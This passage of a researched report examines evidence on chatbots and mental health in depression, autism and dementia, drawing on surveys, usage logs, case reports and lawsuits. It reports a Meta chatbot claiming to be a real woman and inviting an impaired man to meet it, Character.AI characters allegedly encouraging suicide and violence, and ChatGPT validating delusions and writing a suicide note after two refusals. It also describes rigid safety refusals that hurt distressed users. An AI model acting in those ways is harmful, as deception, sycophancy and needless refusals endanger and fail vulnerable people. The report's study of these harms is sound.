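Depression may have played a part in more cases than this, because the six could include someone with depression who asked a chatbot about suicide methods. The categories don't show how many of the 38 were autistic.

The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. We can't tell whether chatbots do more harm than good by comparing 38 with 32, because a psychiatrist is more likely to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it was pleasant company.

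The 38 cases are about one in 1,400 patients, but this isn't a rate of harm either, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and many of the patients may never have used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are few estimates of how many patients use chatbots for this purpose. If, for example, a tenth of the Danish patients had discussed their mental health with a chatbot, the 38 cases would be about one in 140 users. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients tell their clinician that they use a chatbot but not what they discuss with it.

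Mentions of chatbots increased over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, but expects that many more cases have gone unnoticed. The records can't establish that a chatbot caused any of the 38 problems, since some of these patients would have got worse anyway.

### Companionship on Character.AI

Chat histories record real use more directly than questionnaires or clinicians' notes do. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated their conversations.

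Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Language models were used to sort the donated conversations by topic, and emotional or social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%. Some of this was fiction and didn't necessarily reflect the user's own feelings, but some was plainly serious. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the conversations in which people disclosed the most about themselves.

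People who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). Zhang and colleagues also found the link between companionship and lower well-being when they identified companionship from people's own descriptions or their chat histories. The link between intensive use and higher well-being did not appear in the analysis of chat histories. Among people who named companionship as their main purpose, the link with low well-being was stronger for those who chatted more intensively or disclosed more. This pattern did not appear with the other measures of companionship.

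Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, published in August 2026, reports that users in the study with small social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots." But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not observe anyone becoming lonelier. People with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the link between doing so and low well-being was no stronger for them than for others.

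The article also says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks, but the preprint's figures show the opposite. Each extra SD of intensity was associated with a rise in well-being of 0.25 for people with average-sized networks, about 0.36 for those with networks one SD smaller, and 0.14 for those with networks one SD larger. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The figures are equally compatible with intense use helping isolated people more.

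### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI can examine far more conversations than any outside researcher. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers rather than human readers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection towards ChatGPT or a user seeking support.

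The researchers concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The most emotional tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Users who said in a separate survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real.

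Most of the heavy users followed over time showed little change or became less emotional in their conversations, while a small group became more emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the changes. ChatGPT did not record users' gender, whether they had depression or whether they had recently lost a job.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress or reliance in a given week. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people with signs of suicidal planning at more than 1.2 million a week. At a rate of 0.15%, this implies about 800 million weekly users.

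| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that detecting such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that the system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. Out of 800 million users, it would correctly flag 640,000 people, wrongly flag about 560,000 and miss 160,000, so the reported rate would be 0.15%.

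A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people reappeared every week, to 62 million, if they were different every week. The figure also doesn't show what effect ChatGPT had on them. Many would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and for some the conversation may have been the first time they told anyone.

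OpenAI gave no rate for depression, explaining that its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases. A user who spends weeks telling ChatGPT that they are a burden, without mentioning suicide or becoming attached to it, might not appear in any row of the table. Hopkins and colleagues cite a newer OpenAI figure, that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but it is too broad to give a rate for depression.

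### Three explanations for the same correlation

Chatbot use might worsen people's mood, low mood might lead people to use chatbots, or something else might cause both. The surveys are consistent with all three explanations, and Perlis and colleagues say this about their own data.

One possible explanation is that using AI worsens mood. A chatbot could do this by endorsing a depressed person's beliefs or by taking up time they would have spent with friends. This would fit the finding that personal use is linked to worse mood and work use isn't. But the finding also fits the other explanations, because people choose personal use for reasons connected with their mood. People who used AI several times a day were no worse off than those who used it once a day, which suggests that the amount of use isn't what causes harm.

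**Low mood may lead people to use AI.** Someone who can't sleep and doesn't want to wake a friend may open ChatGPT instead. In the US survey, 12.5% of people with at least moderate depressive symptoms used AI daily, compared with just under 10% of everyone else. If low mood led about three in every 100 people with these symptoms to start using AI daily, that would explain the whole unadjusted difference, even if AI had made no one feel worse.

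**A third factor may cause both companion app use and unhappiness.** Unemployment gives people more free time and more to worry about. Having few friends can make someone unhappy and more interested in a companion app. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for the size of people's social networks, the coefficient for companionship shrank from −0.48 to −0.22. This is consistent with isolation explaining some of the link, though part of the change may have come from leaving intensity of use out of the second calculation.

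Autism could explain some of the link between chatbot use and depression. Autistic people have high rates of depression, and if they also use chatbots more than others do, chatbot users will be more depressed on average even if chatbots have no effect on mood. The analysis of the US survey did not adjust for autism or any psychiatric diagnosis.

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. Low mood can lead someone to use a companion app, and using it can then worsen their mood. For example, a man having a bad week might chat to the app instead of going to choir practice, then feel worse because he missed it.

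### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by first recording who uses AI and then seeing whose mood changes. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, using three rounds of US survey data collected over less than seven months. In an emulated trial, researchers use statistical adjustment in place of random assignment to make users and non-users as comparable as they can.

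People who used generative AI several times a week or more did not become more depressed than the rest. The change in their PHQ-9 scores was 0.18 points lower, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. An average increase of a full point relative to the rest, about the size of the gap in the one-off survey, is therefore unlikely over such a short period. This is good evidence against the idea that frequent use quickly makes the average adult more depressed.

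The study is weaker evidence about people who were already depressed. Only 3,109 of the original 19,099 participants returned. If 15% of them were frequent users, as at the start, the study followed about 470 frequent users, of whom perhaps 120 had at least moderate depression. A search for subgroups that responded differently found none, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. The study would also miss harm that occurred before the first questionnaire and then levelled off. Perlis and colleagues accept that vulnerable people might still be harmed.

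Companion apps may have different effects from AI in general. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 returned for the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using them, and to use them for companionship later.

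Zhang and colleagues conclude that continued use predicts lower well-being because it displaces time with other people. The evidence for this is limited, because use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link appears only through use at the second survey, which the researchers measured at the same time as well-being. They also asked about time with other people only in that survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have seen less of their friends and chatted more with AI, which would produce the same figures.

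The proposed effect is also small. People one SD higher in intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these gives a reduction in well-being of about 0.02 SD. The models did not test whether people with low well-being at the start went on to use chatbots more, so they can't rule out that low mood came first.

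Repeated surveys can help show whether a change in one measure comes before a change in another. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a study that surveyed students three times and recorded their PHQ-9 score each time. Adjusting for depression at every round makes loneliness easier to study, but it can also remove from the results any effect a chatbot has on loneliness by first making someone depressed. Three surveys would also miss a cycle that lasts a few days, like the missed choir practice. Short daily questions about mood, combined with records of when people chatted, would be more likely to detect it.

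Experiments remain the best way to determine whether AI use causes depression. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, the users' emotional state did not detectably change. Together with the emulated trial, this suggests that low mood and outside causes explain much of the average link between AI use and depression. It is still unclear whether the kind of conversation that only a few users have makes some depressed people worse.

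### People missing from the data

Depression is the best covered of the three conditions because a survey can screen for it by adding only the nine questions of the PHQ-9. But people in a severe episode may not feel up to answering.

No result above gives a separate figure for people with dementia. The US survey included 4,185 people aged 65 or over, but only 155 of them used AI daily, and it did not report how many had memory problems. People with dementia are less likely to join an online panel, and those who do may not remember how often they used a chatbot or how they felt afterwards. If a relative fills in the form, the answers partly reflect the relative's view. The Danish records don't fill this gap, because three-quarters of the patients were 44 or younger.

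Company logs probably include many people with dementia and many autistic people, but the company rarely knows who they are. If a woman with dementia talks to ChatGPT on her daughter's account, the logs also record the two of them as one user. Guessing a diagnosis from the way someone writes would be unreliable and intrusive. OpenAI could instead ask volunteers to report a diagnosis and let researchers link it to their usage.

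The surveys of depression, autistic traits and Character.AI described here included only adults, so they provide no data on autistic children. Hopkins and colleagues cite an Australian finding that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or assistant, and that 22% of those users had chatted about feelings or challenges, but they give no separate figure for autistic children. Such a survey could ask parents about diagnoses, though it would still miss children who can't answer questions about their feelings.

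## Interviews, case reports and lawsuits

Interviews, online posts and case reports can show why someone turned to a chatbot and what happened next, which questionnaires and usage logs mostly don't record. These accounts come from people who chose to speak, or from their families, so they can't show how common an experience is.

### What autistic users write about ChatGPT

Ma and colleagues searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. A language model discarded a third of the 6,013 results as irrelevant, and two researchers checked its judgement on a sample of 162. One researcher then sorted the remaining 3,984 posts by theme, leaving out any about someone else, such as an autistic husband. The posts described four main uses:

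- **Getting started on tasks.** People who felt stuck typed in everything they had to do and asked ChatGPT to put it in order.
- **Calming down.** One person typed "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that it helped. Others liked not having to mask, or didn't want to overburden the people they loved.
- **Translating.** Users had ChatGPT soften blunt emails and explain what an ambiguous message might mean.
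- **Understanding themselves.** Some recognised their own way of thinking in ChatGPT's literal answers, and felt understood instead of defective.

Ma and colleagues call the first risk "reinforcing delusional thinking", a strong term given that the posts they quote are mainly about self-diagnosis, not psychosis. One user warned that ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you" and is a poor way to find out whether you are autistic. Yet the researchers list a very similar experience among the benefits, in which another user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria and came away with no doubt about being autistic. That user may well be right, but a chatbot that tends to agree would have left someone who was wrong feeling just as sure.

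The second risk comes directly from the translating. One user found ChatGPT so helpful with emails that they could no longer send one without it. Their exchanges went well, but they felt that other people were dealing with an algorithm, and called this "the ultimate masking". This case would have counted as a success in a trial that measured only whether colleagues replied more warmly.

The third risk is moral distress. Some users felt torn between their need for help and their belief that ChatGPT harmed the environment or exploited other people's work, a conflict that better-worded replies would not ease. A few stopped using ChatGPT.

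The researchers' codebook has 239 entries for uses and 50 for risks. Each entry is a distinct idea, which one person or hundreds may have expressed, so the counts don't measure the ratio of good experiences to bad ones.

In *Exploring Companionship and Social Connectedness in Interactions of Groups*, Xygkou-Tsiamoulou (2024) had autistic adults talk to Kuki, an existing chatbot. The participants appreciated how predictable and non-judgemental it was, and some felt more understood and less isolated. However, many dropped out, and those who stayed probably liked Kuki more than those who left. Both studies also depend on people who can write about their experiences.

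### Comfort, and being turned away

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60 who used generative chatbots for problems such as anxiety, depression and loss. Most used Inflection's chatbot, Pi. Most said that chatbots had improved their lives, for instance by lifting their mood or helping them understand a partner. One man had tried using a chatbot more than 50 times and found that it didn't help when his emotions were most intense.

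A few participants preferred chatbots to people in some respects, but more said that chatbots had helped them connect with others. A 60-year-old man who had been depressed said that using one made him more willing to open up and helped him start therapy. The 19 interviews can't show whether chatbots more often increase contact with other people or displace it.

Safety features had also interrupted most of the participants, and some found this hurtful. A young woman told a chatbot that she was depressed and didn't know what to do next, and it advised her to speak to a professional. When she replied that she had called a crisis line and it hadn't helped, the chatbot repeated its advice. An 18-year-old described a similar refusal as losing "your last chance to talk to people". Another user began avoiding anything that might get his messages flagged. People who learn to hide their worst thoughts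 because of a safety feature may become harder to help.

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, looked specifically for bad experiences. They surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental health problems, and recruited nearly all of them on the condition that a chatbot had affected them badly. Participants described incidents such as these:

- A chatbot offered potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder.
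- A person who asked about the symptoms of genetic diseases received distressing personal details about patients.
- A chatbot flagged a question as inappropriate, which the researchers also count as a harmful behaviour.

About half of the 290 incidents analysed interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28% of cases, and up to a year or more in 8%. These figures suggest that some bad experiences are more than a passing annoyance, but they don't measure how common such experiences are among users. Differences in recruitment largely explain why Siddals and colleagues heard mostly praise and Chandra and colleagues heard only complaints.

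### People with memory problems and their carers

The people with early dementia who tried the voice app MindTalker enjoyed it but didn't think it could replace people. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) studied people's expectations of an AI agent that would help with everyday tasks, not their experience of using one. They showed storyboards of the agent to 16 healthy older adults, and to nine people with memory problems together with the relatives who cared for them.

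Some of the healthy participants feared that accepting help from an agent would make them more likely to develop dementia. Yet if their memory did fail, they wanted an agent that already knew them well. This fear and this wish are hard to reconcile, because an agent needs time to learn someone's habits. If a relative installs one early, it may remind the person every day of the dementia they fear.

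The participants with memory problems worried about becoming a burden and hoped an agent could make life easier for their carers. They also thought an agent with detailed information about them could represent their wishes when they no longer could. They and their relatives were concerned about what it would do and how much information it would have about them.

Reactions to drawings are weak evidence of how anyone would feel after a month with a real agent. But the idea of an agent as an advocate deserves attention because it came from the people who would need one. One difficulty is that if the agent and the daughter disagreed about what her mother wanted, the mother might be unable to settle it.

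### The case against restricting users for their own good

Proposals to protect vulnerable users would often limit what a chatbot discusses with them, or for how long. Many disabled people value these tools and object to such limits, and they have a strong argument.

An autistic man who uses ChatGPT to get through a crowded station knows what happened on the days he went without it, while a designer has probably never met him. He can also weigh things that no safety test measures, such as whether he would rather ask a machine for help than ask his sister for the third time that day.

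A restriction should also be judged against the person's alternatives. Many of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed had turned to chatbots because therapy was unavailable, too expensive or had not helped. A chatbot's refusal to talk would not have given them access to a therapist. The refusal itself harmed the woman who had already tried the crisis line.

Sycophancy seems to affect people largely regardless of their personal traits. A rule that restricted it only for people with a diagnosis would treat them unequally, denying them a choice because of their disability while other adults kept it. It would also give people a reason to hide their diagnosis, and a chatbot could not then use that information to help them. Disabled people have long had others make decisions for them with good intentions, and they have reason to be suspicious of another such decision.

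The argument from autonomy has limits, but they don't match diagnostic categories. Respect for autonomy doesn't justify a chatbot claiming to be a real woman, because someone who believes the claim can't make a fully informed choice. Some conditions also affect the judgement a person would use to notice harm. Someone in a manic episode may be delighted with a chatbot that agrees with everything, but when well may wish that someone had stopped the conversation. Adults already make many decisions for children, so the dispute there is partly about which adult should decide.

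Dementia is more complicated because a person's ability to make decisions varies by day and by subject. A woman who can no longer manage a bank account may still know whether she likes talking to a robot.

The case for leaving people alone is therefore strongest for an adult who can see a tool's drawbacks and stop using it, such as the person whose emails no longer sounded like them, and weakest when the system deceives the user or an illness has changed what the user wants.

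### When a companion disappears

Companies also override users' choices, sometimes by taking away a companion. Embodied, which made Moxie, a children's robot that cost about $800, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because it had failed to raise money. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so families expected it to stop talking. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. Embodied provided a letter to help explain the closure to children, and later released software that let owners run the robot without the company's servers.

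Videos like these are evidence that some children were upset that day, but they can't show how many, whether autistic children were more upset than others, or how any of them felt a month later.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In August, it removed the model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some adult users wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

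GPT-4o is also the model that several bereaved families blame in court, according to their lawyers' page, Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*. The warmth that some users missed may be what these families think was dangerous. Keeping the model available for those users would have meant also offering it to people like the relatives these families lost.

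Grief shows that someone was attached, but not that the attachment was bad for them. Few people who grieve for a dog conclude that they should never have had one. But owners usually know that a dog will die, whereas the company behind an AI companion can close with little warning. A person with dementia may not understand or remember an explanation of the loss, and in the Kabochan trial residents' symptoms worsened after the robot was gone.

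More losses of this kind may be coming. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. A new owner could keep, alter or shut down the characters. About half of the users in the survey described earlier thought of a character on the platform as something like a friend or partner.

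### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost while out walking, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*. He had no documented diagnosis of dementia.

Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) uses transcripts that Wongbandue's family provided to describe his romantic conversations on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character made by Meta. It repeatedly told him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave an address. In March 2025 he set off in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

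Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it allows its chatbots to tell users they are real people. Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which are more than 200 pages long, and found no rule against chatbots claiming to be real or suggesting a meeting. Conversations opened with a warning that information might be inaccurate, which is different from a warning that the user is not talking to a person. Wongbandue's family wanted to alert the public, and Reuters mentions no lawsuit.

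He made the journey because a chatbot had told him that a woman was waiting, and his impairment may have made that harder to doubt. He could also have fallen on a journey made for any other reason.

### Three autistic users

**Sewell Setzer III**, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, told The New York Times that he had been diagnosed as a child with mild Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now classify as autism. A therapist later diagnosed him with anxiety and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder.

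Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents, characters sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the app allegedly offered no meaningful safeguard and kept returning to the subject. According to the suit, he died immediately after a character told him to "come home".

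Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with Reuters, but said it prominently tells users that its characters aren't real people. It has also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech bars the claims. The court refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the company's request to appeal, reports in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not settle what caused Sewell's death.

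A trial may never settle the question either, because Garcia reached an agreement with all the defendants, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreements still needed court approval when AFP published *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), circumstances outside the conversation mattered more in Sewell's death, although a chatbot can romanticise suicide or lower a person's inhibitions.

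**J.F.** was a 17-year-old in Texas when his family and another filed their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) against the same companies and founders. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, Character.AI's chatbots convinced him that his parents' two-hour daily limit on free screen time was serious child abuse. They allegedly urged him to fight back and eventually suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response.

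In September 2025, a mother who had until then sued anonymously testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Her account closely matches J.F.'s case. She described her son as a "high-functioning child with autism" and said he had been groomed and psychologically abused through Character.AI.

A Google spokesman told Michigan Public (2024) that user safety was a top concern and that the company took a cautious approach to AI. After Garcia's suit, Character.AI had introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention hotline. The pop-up would not address messages that turn a child against his parents. The January 2026 settlements cover lawsuits in Texas, but AFP doesn't name J.F.'s.

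Autism may not explain J.F.'s reaction, for instance by leading him to take the messages literally, since many teenagers without autism also resent screen-time rules. The complaint's claims would be much the same if he were not autistic, and it also alleges harm to an 11-year-old girl, B.R.

**Jacob Irwin**, a 30-year-old autistic man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, came to believe that he could bend time using his own theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT praised and validated the idea, and he went into hospital twice in May 2025, according to Black Enterprise's *ChatGPT Admits To Driving Man On The Spectrum Into Manic Episode*, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told the Journal that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce existing problems. Irwin sued the company in November 2025.

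The "admission" in the headline is ChatGPT's reply when Irwin's mother asked it what had gone wrong. The reply has little value as evidence, because a model that tends to agree with users will readily generate text accepting blame, and it had no special information about what caused Irwin's mania. The hundreds of pages of conversation she found are much better evidence, because they record what ChatGPT wrote to him at the time.

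### Two deaths after long use of ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had a therapist, and had first used the word "depression" to her parents a few months before her death. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) does not report a formal diagnosis. Months after she died, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Much of it was about recipes, job applications and names for a puppy, but she had also used a popular Reddit prompt to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry.

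Harry's advice was often sound. When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and listed steps, including professional help, a safety plan and a crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked. Her therapist, parents and best friend did not know how serious things were.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for the report, said that ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked first about the suicidal thoughts, and then about why she didn't want to tell anyone. This failure is subtler than praising a delusion, and a test that checked only whether each reply mentioned a crisis line could miss it.

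Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that Rottenberg might have confided in someone if she had not had Harry. *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), a post on the blog Up@dawn 2.0, quotes Reiley's New York Times essay, in which she writes that "Harry didn't kill Sophie" but catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, and Reiley now campaigns for regulation.

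The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, sued after his death. Shamblin first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which brought the case and lists it as current, he became increasingly dependent on ChatGPT and withdrew from the people around him. The complaint alleges that in a four-hour conversation before his death, ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal plans instead of directing him to help. The firm's summary doesn't mention a diagnosis of depression, and suicidal thoughts alone don't establish one.

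In an earlier suit, filed in August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI over their son's death. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT was trained to direct people to professional help, but acknowledged that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

### What a case can establish

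A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote to a person in a particular state. It can also reveal which safeguard was missing or failed. A single failure is enough to show that a safeguard is unreliable, but in three of the cases below, the failure is so far only one side's allegation.

| Person | Safeguard that was missing or failed | What nobody can know from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Wongbandue | A rule against claiming to be a real person | Whether he would have wandered off and been hurt anyway |
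| Setzer | An interruption when he expressed suicidal thoughts (alleged) | Whether he would have lived without the app |
| J.F. | A block on encouraging violence against his parents (alleged) | How bad the conflict at home would have become |
| Irwin | A challenge to an implausible theory | Whether mania began first and led to the long conversations |
| Rottenberg | A refusal that held, and a connection to a trained person | Whether she would have told someone else |
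| Shamblin | Direction to help in the last conversation (alleged) | Whether he would have accepted it |

The right-hand column is the reason cases can't replace trials. With products this popular, some deaths will follow a conversation by coincidence. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. That would be about 72,000 deaths a year, or 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by just 1%, it would cause 720 deaths a year, and newspapers might report very few of them. We therefore can't tell from a small number of known cases whether the product is harmless or dangerous.

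When someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, what the chatbot said is better evidence that it contributed than when the conversation took place. A conversation about recipes the night before doesn't suggest that the chatbot played a part. If it had encouraged suicide for hours, that would be hard to dismiss, though the person most likely to seek out such a conversation may already have been at the greatest risk.

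Published cases are also hard to count. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 publications as cases in which chatbot use accompanied psychiatric problems. These publications include reviews, opinion articles and a survey of students. One is the Danish search of medical records, with 38 patients, and another is a review of 36 cases from the media.

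One of the 35 is a series by Altinisik and colleagues about three autistic males aged 30, 17 and 14. The 30-year-old had mania, the 17-year-old harmed himself and withdrew from people, and the 14-year-old died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. The three closely resemble Irwin, J.F. and Setzer. If they are the same people, the series adds a psychiatric interpretation but no new cases, and a reader who counted cases from both the medical literature and newspapers would count them twice.

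The known cases are also not a representative sample, because someone has to find the conversations. In the Irwin and Rottenberg cases, this happened only because a relative or friend looked. An older person's family may never think to check their phone for chatbot conversations. In the review of media reports, the worst outcomes were disproportionately among adolescents, which may be because they are in greater danger or because journalists are more interested in them. Chung (2026) concludes that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can establish whether the harms reported in the media match clinical risk.

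Good outcomes are even less likely to appear in these sources. Someone who was helped through a bereavement has no grounds to sue, and news outlets are unlikely to report that a person felt calmer at a swimming pool. One woman told Siddals and colleagues that without her chatbot she "would not have survived this way". Like the plaintiffs in the lawsuits, she can't know what would have happened otherwise. A psychiatric clinic could collect a fairer set of cases by asking every new patient whether they use a chatbot, and recording helpful and harmful conversations in equal detail.

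## Design and evaluation safeguards

Some of the people in those cases might have been safer with a chatbot that agreed less, stopped sooner or put them in touch with someone. Developers already use several such safeguards, and researchers have proposed others. Most published measurements cover what chatbots write in tests, and very few cover how anyone felt afterwards.

### Less validation and fewer emotional appeals

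For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm a conversation down and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* compares the August and October versions on tests where 1 is a perfect score. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and the score for "mental health" rose from 0.273 to 0.926. The "mental health" test covers signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, not depression.

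These gains are hard to translate into benefits for ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two chatbots each fail in a random 5% of conversations. On a test made up entirely of the first chatbot's failures, the first would score 0 and the second about 0.95, although neither is better. OpenAI's update may well have improved the model, but these scores can't show by how much.

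Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic's reviewers found that, in conversations about disordered eating, the model was less likely than its predecessor to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Fewer such promises could also help autistic children who would take them literally.

The reviewers also found a weakness in conversations about self-harm, where the model sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The right reply is hard to specify because someone who rang a crisis line and felt worse is probably telling the truth, and a chatbot that dismisses this will sound like the ones that hurt the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed. The chatbot could accept the user's account of that call without agreeing that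 the next one would go the same way.

Written instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic tested its Claude model Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, with another Claude model playing the users. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations without instructions (margin of error 14 points) and in 94% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own app (margin 7 points). Other companies can build products on the same model with their own instructions, or none, so a talking toy or care-home robot that runs on Claude may not do as well. Anthropic encourages those companies to add comparable safeguards.

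The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's tests measure whether a reply breaks the company's policy, when what matters is whether it helps or harms the user. The objection is fair, because a reply can follow every rule and still leave a depressed person feeling dismissed.

### Breaks and handover to people

ChatGPT reminds users, including teenagers, to take a break during long sessions. The reminders are meant to help people notice how long they have been talking and do something else. The evidence for an emotional benefit is thin. Even two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness only slightly in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and a message that users can dismiss in a second is a much weaker intervention. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by showing them to a random half of willing users and asking all of them about their mood and sleep the next day.

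The interruption itself can also be upsetting. Some residents in the PARO trial became angry when the assistant took the seal away. An autistic user settled in a calming routine might cope better with a timer visible from the start than with a sudden message. Researchers would need to test this with autistic users who differ in how they respond to time limits.

Handing a user over to a person usually means giving them a telephone number. OpenAI has expanded access to crisis hotlines, and it trains its model to encourage teenagers in difficulty to contact parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. It also moves sensitive conversations to safer models. A user who is attached to one model's style might notice the change and feel as if a person had left, though this is conjecture.

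The Therabot trial came closer to a real handover, because staff read the conversations and stepped in. Doing this for a popular product would be expensive. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Giving each of them 15 minutes of a trained person's time would take 300,000 hours a week, or 7,500 people working 40 hours each. A large company could pay for that, but recruiting so many trained people might draw staff away from crisis services.

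A simpler option is to ask users, when they are well, to name someone the chatbot should suggest if they become distressed. Rottenberg had parents, a therapist and a close friend, so a chatbot could have suggested someone more personal than a hotline. But she wanted to keep her suicidal thoughts from them, and a suggestion alone would not have overcome that.

### A second model that watches and advises

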